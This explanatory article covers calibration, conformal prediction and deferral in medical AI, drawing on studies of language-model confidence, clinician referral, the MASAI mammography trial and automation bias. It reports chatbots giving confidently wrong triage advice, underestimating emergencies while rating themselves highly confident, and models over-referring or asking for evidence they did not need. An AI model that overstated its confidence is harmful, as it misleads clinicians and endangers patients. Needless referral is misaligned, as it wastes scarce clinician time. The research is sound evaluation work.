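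If α is the acceptable error rate, Y the true label, and C(X) the list for a patient with inputs X, the guarantee is P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α. It holds even for a bad model, which produces longer lists. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) explains that the guarantee requires only exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration and new patients would not change the joint probability of their data. A new scanner or an epidemic can break that assumption.

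The guarantee is also an average over all patients. If 5% of patients have a rare disease, the list could include the right diagnosis for only 33% of them and 93% of the other patients, and the overall figure would still be 90%. Setting a separate threshold for each group of patients can help, if each group is large enough.

The size of the calibration set matters more than the theory might suggest. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, classified images of colon tissue with a 90% target. When they used only 10 images for calibration, 19% of the calibrations produced lists that included the correct label less than 85% of the time. With 200 images, this no longer happened. With 10 images, the threshold is the largest of ten numbers, so it will be too low if all ten images happen to come from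 the easiest 85%, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. A hospital normally calibrates once and then uses the result for months, so a threshold that is too low may stay in use for that long.

### Perfect calibration to the wrong label

All of these guarantees are about Y, the recorded label. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a sepsis risk of 20%, and 200 of them later have a recorded diagnosis of sepsis. The score is perfectly calibrated. Clinicians then review all 1,000 charts and find that 280 patients had sepsis:

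P(Y = 1 | score = 0.20) = 0.20

P(Y* = 1 | score = 0.20) = 0.28

Ordinary recalibration could make matters worse here. If another model had correctly given these patients a risk of 28%, it would appear to overestimate the risk when compared with the records, and recalibration would lower the score to 20%. A conformal list has the same limitation, because it is designed only to include the diagnosis that somebody will record. The cost algorithm was also well calibrated for cost in both Black and White patients.

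The remedy is to have clinicians judge a sample of patients without relying on the label, and then to check and recalibrate the model against their judgements. This works better with a larger sample. If clinicians review 100 randomly chosen patients with a score of 20% and find sepsis in 28, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 37%, so the hospital couldn't quite rule out that the score was right. Reviewing 400 patients would narrow the interval to between 24% and 32%.

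A hospital can get a similarly precise estimate from fewer chart reviews by sampling mainly patients without a recorded diagnosis. If every recorded diagnosis is correct, the 80 missing cases are all among these 800 patients. Suppose clinicians review 100 of them and find 10 cases. The estimate is again 280 cases in total, with an interval from about 233 to 327, which is nearly as precise as the estimate from 400 random reviews. Clinicians should still check some of the recorded diagnoses, since a few are probably wrong.

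With few reviewed patients, estimating only the parameter *a* in the logistic formula is safest. The value that raises 20% to 28% also raises 50% to 61%, which is right only if the records understate the odds of sepsis by the same factor at every score and in every group. For groups A and B in the first section, no single rising curve can turn the labels' 18% and 12% into the true 20% and 30%. The hospital would need a separate curve for each group, and enough reviewed patients in each to fit it.

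Chart review has blind spots of its own, because clinicians cannot find an illness that left no trace in the chart.

### Language models' stated confidence

Developers can get a confidence figure from a language model by prompting it to state one, reading the probabilities it gives to the words of its answer, or running the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. Prompting is the easiest and needs no access to the model's internals, but *Just how sure are you?* (2026) reports that the figures it produces are poorly calibrated without further training.

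Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, tested six models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions for medical students, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, a second prompt asked the model to rate its confidence in that answer from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
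| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but had the second worst calibration, so a hospital cannot infer one from the other. An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10 can reflect underconfidence, as when a model always gives 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time. It therefore does not imply, as Boie and colleagues claim, confidently wrong advice in at least one decision in ten.

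These models are all more than a year old, and exam questions with a fixed answer key are a fairly easy test. Results on other tasks have been worse, though mostly with older or smaller models. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* found almost no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy (0.124 at best) in answers written for patients, and the models gave 88.4% of their worst errors with high confidence. On questions about medical images, *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that no prompt wording consistently improved calibration in small models. Running the question several times worked better than asking for a confidence figure, but it takes more computing.

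### Errors that the average hides

In the exam study, the average ECE ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Some of that spread is probably chance, because each specialty had only 100 questions, but a threefold difference is large enough that vendors should report calibration for each specialty.

*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) shows that if a model's scores are too high for one kind of case and too low for another, the errors can cancel out in a chart that groups cases only by score, making the model look well calibrated.

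Miscalibration is especially easy to miss for rare conditions because the expected calibration error (ECE) measures gaps in percentage points. Suppose a model assigns each of 1,000 patients a 1% risk of a disease, and 30 of them have it. The gap is only 2 points, yet the disease is three times as common as the model predicts. For rare conditions, the ratio of observed to expected cases (here 30 to 10) is more informative.

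In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) trained a model on intensive-care records and chest X-rays to predict 25 conditions. Its average expected calibration error (ECE) was about 2%. Among patients who had the condition in question, the error was 49%, and for several rarer conditions it was over 85%. These higher figures at first seem to show a far bigger problem.

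But that second measure would also penalise a perfectly calibrated model. If 5% of patients have a condition and a model gives everyone a 5% risk, it is perfectly calibrated, but its error among patients with the condition is 95 percentage points. The result is better read as evidence that the model seldom gave high probabilities to patients with rare conditions, which is a different weakness from miscalibration. Temperature scaling barely changed the average ECE, but giving rare conditions more weight during training raised it from 2.1% to 4.9%, as one would expect from Autor and colleagues' experiments with weighted losses.

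### Training a model to output probabilities

Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, argue that much of the trouble comes from making models write their answers as text. A language model's training concerns the probability of the next word, which is not the probability that a diagnosis is correct. Their system therefore skips the writing. It starts from MedGemma 1.5, a small medical model from Google, and works as follows:

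1. The model receives an image, a question and a list of possible answers, each followed by a marker.
2. A small added network calculates a score z for each answer from the model's internal state at its marker.
3. The scores become probabilities that add up to 1, using pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ).
4. Training applies the ordinary logarithmic loss to the probability of the recorded answer.

For comparison, Tang and Chen trained the same base model on the same 23,558 cases to write its answers, then calculated its probabilities from how likely it was to write each possible answer. The table gives the ECE on 726 new cases.

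| Task | Model that writes answers | OmniMed-Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying an image | 0.259 | 0.081 |
| Detecting findings on chest X-rays | 0.298 | 0.011 |
| Counting blood cells | 0.420 | 0.041 |
| Measuring heart function or grading the retina | 0.127 | 0.091 |

The two models were about equally accurate except at counting cells, where the model that writes answers had an average error of 2.1 cells, compared with 2.5 for OmniMed-Jev.

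The X-ray result is the most striking and probably the least informative. The comparison model had learned to write a list of findings, but Tang and Chen obtained its probabilities by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each finding. It answered only 52% of those questions correctly, which is close to chance, so the test is weak evidence of how well it would perform in the format it had learned. OmniMed-Jev was right 93.5% of the time, but most findings are absent from most X-rays, so "no" is usually the correct answer. Assigning 93.5% confidence to every one of its answers would give an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero.

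Image classification is a fairer comparison, and there the ECE fell by more than two thirds. But this result comes from only 200 images, and temperature scaling might have closed some of the gap with much less work. OmniMed-Jev also learned from 155,729 decisions, because each X-ray supplied 13 or 14, while the other model learned from one written answer per case. Tang and Chen acknowledge that they cannot separate this advantage from the effect of the new output format.

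In diagnosis, the right answer may be missing from the list of options. When Tang and Chen added "none" as an option, the model gave it an average probability of 40% in cases it got right and 17% in cases it got wrong, which is the reverse of what a doctor would need. They report this pattern as unexplained.

They also state that the model's confidence is the probability that an answer matches the recorded one, "not the probability that a disease is present". For many of the chest X-rays, the recorded answer came from software that extracted findings from radiologists' reports, so for those X-rays a well-calibrated 90% means a 90% chance of agreeing with the software.

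### "Humble" AI

A confidence figure can also prompt the system to collect more information. *Beyond overconfidence* (Cajas Ordóñez, Castro and colleagues, 2026) proposes BODHI, a framework for medical AI that discloses the limits of its knowledge. In the paper's opening example, a hypothetical system estimates a 72% probability that a 78-year-old has fluid in the lungs, then alerts the doctor that its training data came mostly from younger patients.

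A later version of the framework adds an "Epistemic Virtue Score", which checks whether the model's confidence is higher than the evidence supports. If it is, the system can request a particular test or more of the patient's history, or recommend a specialist, according to MIT News' *How to create “humble” AI*. According to the *BODHI Framework* project page, the system sorts cases by complexity and confidence. It proceeds with simple cases when its confidence is high, considers alternatives in complex ones, asks for clarification when its confidence is low, and passes the case to a human expert when the stakes are also high.

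Arslan and colleagues (2026) tested BODHI on 200 difficult HealthBench cases with two small OpenAI models, running each case five times. The share of replies with appropriate clarifying questions rose from 7.8% to 97.3% for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 0% to 73.5% for GPT-4o-mini. Overall quality rose by 16.6 percentage points for GPT-4.1-mini but only 2.2 for GPT-4o-mini.

Developers can get a model to ask questions, at least in written cases. But a system that asks in 97% of cases may do so whether or not it needs more information, and the published figures do not show that it asks more often when its answer would be wrong. No clinicians or patients took part. The team is now building the framework into systems based on hospital data and introducing it to clinicians at Beth Israel Lahey Health in the Boston area.

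Having the system request more data is a promising response to a proxy problem, because a new blood test or the patient's own account can supply information about Y* that the record lacks. But a model trained on labels like group B's may assign high confidence to the prediction that a rarely tested patient is healthy. If only low confidence triggers a request, the system would not request the test that would reveal the illness. Developers could reduce this risk by also triggering a request whenever a patient belongs to a group that clinicians seldom test.

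### Showing confidence to clinicians

Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted to see a heat map and a confidence level for each finding, though they disagreed about how much the confidence level mattered. A review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found only two studies that had tested whether showing the system's confidence improves clinicians' decisions. In one, it improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the system showed high certainty.

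Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, report a similar pattern among 28 clinicians who diagnosed breast ultrasound images. When the system showed a confidence below 90%, clinicians trusted and agreed with it less and took longer. When it showed 90% or more, their accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower, which the researchers attribute to overreliance on a system that was right 81% of the time. The evidence for that explanation is thin, because trust did not rise significantly. All the clinicians also saw the displays in the same order, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

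Trust is a poor measure of success. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed a system's outlines of diseased tissue on MRI scans. When they could see where the system was uncertain, they rated their trust in it at 3.8 out of 5 instead of 3.2, and took 39 seconds per scan instead of 45. The experiment measured trust, perceived quality and speed, but not whether the physicians caught more of the system's mistakes. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that it is also still unclear how lists of possible diagnoses affect decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty.

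Until there are better studies, the display should at least name the label, as the record suggested for the back-pain tool does. The model in the earlier example could show "Of 100 patients with this score, about 20 are later diagnosed with sepsis. Chart review suggests that 23 to 33 have it" instead of "Sepsis risk: 20%". A doctor who starts antibiotics at a risk of 25% would hold off after seeing only the 20% figure, but might well treat after reading the fuller message.

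## Referring cases to a clinician

A hospital can also use a model's stated confidence to decide who handles a case. In selective prediction, the system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise abstains. Abstention alone leaves the patient without a decision, so medical systems usually refer those cases to a clinician, which the technical literature calls deferral.

### The threshold rule

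Let m(x) be the probability that the model is wrong about a patient with inputs x, h the probability that a clinician is wrong, and r the cost of a review, measured in errors. If all errors are equally bad, the hospital should refer a case when

m(x) > h + r

Suppose clinicians are wrong in 5% of cases, and the hospital would accept one more error to avoid 100 reviews, so that r is 1%. The hospital should then refer every case in which the model's chance of error is above 6%. The table applies this rule to 1,000 invented patients.

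| Patients | Model's chance of error | Cost if the model decides | Cost if a clinician decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 2% | 14 | 42 |
| 200 | 10% | 20 | 12 |
| 100 | 30% | 30 | 6 |

Leaving every case to the model results in 64 errors, and sending every case to clinicians results in the equivalent of 60. Referring only the last two groups gives a total of 14 + 12 + 6 = 32.

When some errors are worse than others, the hospital has to compare the expected harm from each answer. If missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a "no cancer" answer with a 1% chance of being wrong has an expected harm of 0.2 false alarms. A "cancer" answer with a 10% chance of being wrong has an expected harm of 0.1 false alarms. If a clinician would do equally well on both cases, it is therefore better to refer the "no cancer" case, even though that answer is less likely to be wrong.

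The rule requires calibrated probabilities and a model that is right more often when it is more confident. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, proves that raising the confidence threshold never lowers accuracy on the answered cases if and only if there is no "inversion zone", a band of confidence in which the model is more accurate than it is above that band. Suppose a model is right in 85 of 100 cases at medium confidence and in 75 of 100 at high confidence. Answering all 200 gives 80% accuracy, and referring the medium-confidence cases to a clinician lowers accuracy on the rest to 75%.

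In Doku's experiments on film ratings, online shopping and hospital records, a system's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy when it had little data about a case. Confidence was a worse guide when the data left out relevant context, such as a change over time. For example, a patient with a long record may get a confident prediction even though the record doesn't show that they stopped taking their tablets last month.

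### Training a router

The threshold rule above uses one error rate for clinicians, but clinicians also find some cases harder than others. If they misread 40% of blurred scans and the model misreads 30%, referring those scans makes things worse. In learning to defer, developers train a router on past cases that show where the model and the clinician each went wrong. For each case the router chooses d, the probability of referral, and a simple version of its loss is

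loss = (1 − d) × C_model + d × (C_clinician + r)

where the two C terms are the costs of the model's and the clinician's errors on that case. Training raises d for the kinds of case in which C_clinician + r tends to be smaller than C_model.

*MPD²-Router* (Zhan, 2026) extends this loss to a group of clinicians who screen eye images for glaucoma. The loss penalises a missed case more than a false alarm and adds a penalty for each reader's time. The router can choose only readers who are available, and training also penalises it if its average referral rate exceeds a set limit. On three collections of images, the router lowered the combined penalty for errors and reader time compared with the classifier alone. Only one collection included ophthalmologists' own glaucoma decisions, so part of the result depends on reader decisions that Zhan had to construct.

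An earlier example is CoDoC, which Google DeepMind and its partners published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. It learns when to rely on the AI and when to rely on the clinician, based on the AI's score. To learn this, it needs the AI's score, the clinician's decision, and the patient's true condition, established by a biopsy or later follow-up, for each past case. In a simulation on stored British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual double reading while missing no more cancers, and it would have cut clinicians' workload by 66%. No radiologist worked with the system during the study.

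### The Swedish mammography trial

Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested a related design on patients. Two radiologists normally read every scan. In the trial's AI group, commercial software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. At least one radiologist therefore read every scan, and the score determined only whether a second did.

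The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading. Its main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) defines as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. That is about 82 women against 93. The difference was not statistically significant, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, but the trial was designed to show only that AI support was no worse.

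Screening with AI support also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and radiologists did 44% less reading. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans had a single reader, so 100 scans needed roughly 110 readings instead of 200, which is consistent with that reduction.

The interval cancer rate is better evidence than the detection rate, because finding more tumours may partly mean finding harmless ones. A cancer that a woman develops after a clear scan does not depend on how the software or the radiologist assessed the scan. MASAI is good evidence that one radiologist could safely read most scans in this programme without a second reader. It can't show how much of the benefit came from the routing, because the software also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists, as The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported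 Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* notes. The results also don't include deaths from breast cancer.

A more cautious design keeps both radiologists and uses the software only to add cases. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that in another study, ScreenTrustCAD, scans above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected them. This can catch cancers that both radiologists missed, but they still have to read every scan.

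### Language models that refer or abstain

*ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, 2026) applies a threshold to cases of lung nodules, small spots on a CT scan that may be cancer. A language model reads a one-sentence description of the nodule and states its confidence, which the researchers recalibrate using data from other patients. If the resulting probability of cancer is between 22% and 78%, the system passes the case on. It did this for 23.5% of 955 nodules and reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 83.0% for the best language model alone. Without recalibration, the system would have passed on about 35% of cases and performed slightly worse.

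The "specialist" that receives these cases is an image-reading neural network, not a doctor. It reached 85.1% on its own, so the gain from combining the two models is small. The labels are radiologists' opinions of how malignant each nodule looked, and pathology did not confirm them. Islam and colleagues also left out nodules with a middling rating, which are the ones a doctor would most want the system to refer. The descriptions also come from radiologists' ratings, so somebody has to read the scan before the language model can help.

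Abstention also combines cases where the model should ask another question with cases where the patient needs a doctor. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three models 50 synthetic cases, each shown with a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the evidence. The models could diagnose, ask for one more fact, or refer. They did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations. Even when it had all the evidence, Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more half the time.

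Yang and Wu then compared Qwen's choices among three options with its choices when it could only diagnose or abstain. With three options, it avoided 14 of its 32 wrong diagnoses, 13 of them by referring the case. But it made at least 12 new wrong diagnoses in other cases, so the total fell only to 30. It also failed to make 43 of the 105 diagnoses it had got right with two options. Qwen diagnosed somewhat more often when it chose its own question than when it was given a random one, but its diagnoses were no more accurate (65% against 67%). There is no agreed answer on which cases should have been referred, so the study can't show how many of the referrals were sensible.

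A model can also delay its diagnosis until it has enough information. In *DoC*, Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026) trained a small model to do this as it followed conversations between clinicians and patients. Its first diagnosis was right 76.7% of the time in simulated emergency calls, but only 51.2% in interviews from medical examinations.

Language models seldom abstain by default. Yang and Wu cite two 2026 benchmarks. MedQAbstain found that models often commit to an answer even when they have an explicit option to abstain. MedAbstain found that models that diagnose well are not necessarily good at deciding when to abstain.

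Asking a chatbot to rate its confidence may not help identify which cases to refer to a clinician. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, tested chatbots on 112 written cases. The chatbots underestimated the urgency in 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%) and rated their confidence as high in all 23. Confidence was also high in 95.6% of all trials with a rating. A hospital that referred only low-confidence answers would have caught none of the missed emergencies. In many of these, the chatbot identified severe deterioration but recommended a slower response because there was no active suicidal intent or violence.

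### Does the test format cause the failures?

Advice about how soon to see a clinician is a kind of referral, and researchers disagree about how often AI gets it wrong. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 60 written cases under 16 sets of conditions. The tool recommended slower care than the patient needed in 52% of emergencies.

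In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) object that the test made the tool choose one of four letters and did not let it ask clarifying questions. They also point out that the 52% came from only four cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. They gave those cases to six other models in several formats.

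| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 21% |

All the free-text failures on the rewritten cases were answers that AI judges had put in the second most urgent category. They typically told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a ketone test was high. A judge has to assign a single category letter to such a plan. A doctor who checked two of these answers considered them appropriate and safe.

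In an earlier version of the paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued that natural conversation restores the models' performance, but they now withdraw that as a general claim. Across all 60 cases, free-text answers to the rewritten versions scored slightly worse than answers in the original format (78.7% against 81.8%). *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal states of three small open models. While a model was reading a case, its internal state showed whether the case was an emergency equally clearly in both formats. That signal weakened when the model had to pick a letter as its answer.

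The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often such tools fail in ordinary use. But the tools may still be unsafe. ChatGPT Health was not among the six models, and the six models usually rated one of the asthma cases too low in every format, although the doctor who checked the answers doubted that this case was an emergency. A better test would let the model ask questions and give it scripted answers before scoring its advice.

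### Why confidence misses proxy errors

All these methods identify cases in which the model may have predicted its label incorrectly. The algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness often predicted cost correctly, even for sick patients who got little care, so a rule based on its confidence would have given no reason to refer them.

A trained router has the same fault. *L2D-Clinical* (Kondadadi and Ortega, 2026) trains a router to pass difficult medical text from a small classifier to a language model. The router learns to predict e(x), which is 1 if the classifier's answer differs from the recorded label and 0 if it matches. If the label is a proxy, e(x) is 0 whenever the classifier matches it, even when that answer is bad for the patient.

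Referring cases to a clinician can make the problem worse, because the label also determines when the clinician counts as wrong. In groups A and B from the first section, the records code every untested person as healthy. Suppose a model classifies everyone as healthy, while a clinician diagnoses everyone correctly. The table shows how a router would score the model and the clinician per 100 patients.

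| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who have the disease | 20 | 30 |
| Patients recorded as having it | 18 | 12 |
| Model's errors according to the records | 18 | 12 |
| Perfect clinician's errors according to the records | 2 | 18 |
| What the router learns | Refer | Do not refer |

The clinician is marked wrong about 18 patients in group B because they are ill but were never tested. The router therefore learns not to refer patients from the sicker group to the clinician, the only one who would have found the disease. CoDoC is less exposed to this problem because its labels come from biopsies and follow-up.

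### Triggers that do not depend on the label

A hospital can refer some cases for reasons unrelated to the model's confidence, such as when a model trained on another label gives a very different result. For example, a hospital that used the cost score could train a second model to predict active chronic conditions, and refer patients who rank much higher on illness than on cost.

Zhan's router includes a similar comparison, between the classifier's probability of glaucoma and an estimate based on the shape of the optic nerve. But Zhan trained the router on the glaucoma label, so it will act on a disagreement only if disagreements predict errors measured against that label. To catch proxy errors, the hospital should add a fixed rule outside the router that refers any case with a disagreement to a clinician. This rule will still miss patients whom both labels miss, such as people who never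 see a doctor.

Software can also measure how much a scan or record differs from the training data, and check whether an image is too blurred to read. Zhan's router uses both checks. They help with a new scanner or a rare condition, but they wouldn't flag group B, because its members are common in the training data and only their labels are wrong.

For patients like those in group B, the hospital needs a referral rule based on testing records. It could refer anyone whom clinicians have not tested for several years, or anyone from a group with a low testing rate, regardless of the score. In group B, 60 of every 100 people are untested, and 18 of those 60 have the disease. The referral has to lead to a test, not just a chart review.

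Clinicians can audit a random sample of the patients whom the system did not refer, which requires no theory about where the errors are. If they examine 200 patients and find no errors, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the error rate among unreferred patients is below 1.5%, because a rate of 1.5% would produce a clean sample only about 5% of the time (0.985²⁰⁰). But that rate is an average across groups. If group B makes up 5% of these patients, the sample will include only about ten of its members, so the hospital should sample more of them.

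Finally, any clinician or patient should be able to request a review without having to prove that the system is wrong. Patients know about pain, side effects and skipped doses that may be missing from the record. But people who distrust the hospital, or don't know that software has scored them, are unlikely to ask, so requests should supplement the other triggers rather than replace them.

### What clinicians do when the system abstains

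The threshold rule assumes that a clinician who receives a referred case will do as well as one who never had a model. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025), where 259 clinicians diagnosed and treated hospital patients in test cases. Their accuracy was 66% without AI and 56% when they saw inaccurate predictions. When the system withheld those predictions and told the clinicians it had abstained, accuracy was 64%.

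Abstention therefore prevented most of the harm from bad advice, but it changed the kind of mistakes clinicians made. Clinicians who learned that the model had abstained missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than clinicians who had no model. Tang and Chen cite the study as evidence that deferral "relocates error rather than removing it".

Clinicians may have taken the abstention as a sign that there was nothing clear to find. Similar overall accuracy is not reassuring if a missed disease is worse than an unnecessary treatment. If clinicians' error rate on referred cases is 8% instead of the 5% they achieve without a model, the hospital should raise its referral threshold from 6% to 9%. It should measure clinicians' error rate on cases that arrive with the referral message attached.

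### Clinicians' time

In the first example, the rule referred 300 of 1,000 patients. If clinicians have time for only 200, the hospital should send them the 100 riskiest cases and half of the middle group, which raises the total cost only slightly, from 32 to 36. This approach ranks patients by the model's own estimate of its chance of error, so it would put random audits and patients with unreliable records last. The hospital should therefore reserve some review time for them.

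Clinicians' time is already short in some fields. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a shortage of radiologists in screening programmes, just as guidelines extend screening to more age groups. A system that refers too readily makes such shortages worse. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, 97% of the chatbots' errors in judging urgency were overestimates. Overestimating urgency is safer for the individual patient than underestimating it, but it can delay care for others.

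The hospital also has to decide what happens when nobody is free to review a case. Zhan's router lets the classifier's answer stand, which in a clinic would make a case that should have been referred look settled. It would be safer to mark the case as waiting for review, with a deadline and a named person who takes over if the deadline passes.

### What a referral message should contain

If the system reports only "no prediction available", the clinician has to guess what that means. The message should give the reason for the referral, because an unfamiliar scan and a missing blood test require different responses. It should also state the decision the clinician has to make and the deadline for making it. For a sepsis model, the message might read: "No sepsis estimate. The system was trained on few patients with a recent transplant. This does not mean that the risk is low. Please assess the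 patient by 14:00."

Whether a referral should include the model's prediction depends on why the case was referred. If two models disagree, the clinician needs to see both predictions and which outcome each model predicts, such as cost or chronic illness. In a random audit, the software should hide the prediction until the clinician has recorded an independent judgement, since the audit is of little use if the clinician simply agrees with the score.

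## Clinician review and monitoring after deployment

Most cases don't trigger a referral rule, so a clinician sees the system's score or advice and decides what to do with it. Hospitals often treat this review as their main protection against bad output. Clinicians are better placed to catch an error in one case than a wrong proxy, which usually shows up only across many cases. Hospitals can also evaluate the system as a whole using the outcomes of thousands of patients.

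### When the advice is wrong

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. The review *Augmentation or erosion* takes its clearest estimate of the bias in medicine from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

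| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment shows that a capable reviewer can examine an image and still accept a wrong rating of it. It can't show how often real tools mislead radiologists, because the product was imaginary and its error rate was high.

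Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested something closer to a proxy error. They gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states written cases of acute respiratory failure, with laboratory results and chest X-rays, and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each clinician was to see two cases without AI, three with a standard model, and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely for anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

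About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that each prediction was based on. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how much the models changed that figure, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of them clearly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density. To benefit from such a map, a clinician has to realise that low bone density indicates age, and that the model is therefore using the patient's age to diagnose pneumonia.

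Explanations have added little in some other studies too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that neither a model's standard output nor its list of possible diagnoses significantly improved on the accuracy of unaided doctors. Other formats may do better, since the format had a large effect.

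Training clinicians about AI has not solved the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

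Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors who got unaltered recommendations. Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced automation bias, but considerable bias remained even among doctors who were free to ignore the advice.

### What review still catches

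The same figures suggest that doctors rejected or ignored the flawed recommendations more often than they followed them. If the doctors given flawed recommendations did as well as the others on the three sound cases, they must have got about 62% of the flawed cases right (2 × 76.1 − 90.5 = 61.7). Doctors who saw a single recommendation in the sepsis experiment also chose much better than the model did.

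Doctors may copy AI less in real clinics than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA. The researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes which consultations had involved PreA, and did little better than guessing. They also found no significant differences in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the doctors were not pasting in the chatbot's conclusions, but weaker evidence that their review worked, because doctors who ignored the chatbot would have produced the same result.

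Clinicians can also disregard good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own.

Review is still worth having for mistakes that a clinician can recognise, such as a drug to which the patient is allergic.

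### Why a wrong proxy looks normal in a single case

In these experiments, the researchers planted errors that conflicted with the evidence in front of the clinician, but a proxy error often conflicts with none of that evidence. For example, clinicians seldom test members of group B from the first section, so disease is missing from both their charts and the labels used to train the model. The model gives each of them a 12% risk of disease, when the true figure is 30%. A doctor who looks up such a patient finds no diagnosis and no abnormal results, so 12% seems reasonable.

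Suppose the doctor is suspicious anyway and tests ten of these patients. On average, three will have the disease. But three or more would turn up about 11% of the time even if the 12% estimate were right, so the doctor could reasonably put the result down to chance. A hospital that tested 100 patients would find about 30 cases on average, instead of the 12 the estimate predicts, and chance would be very unlikely to explain that difference.

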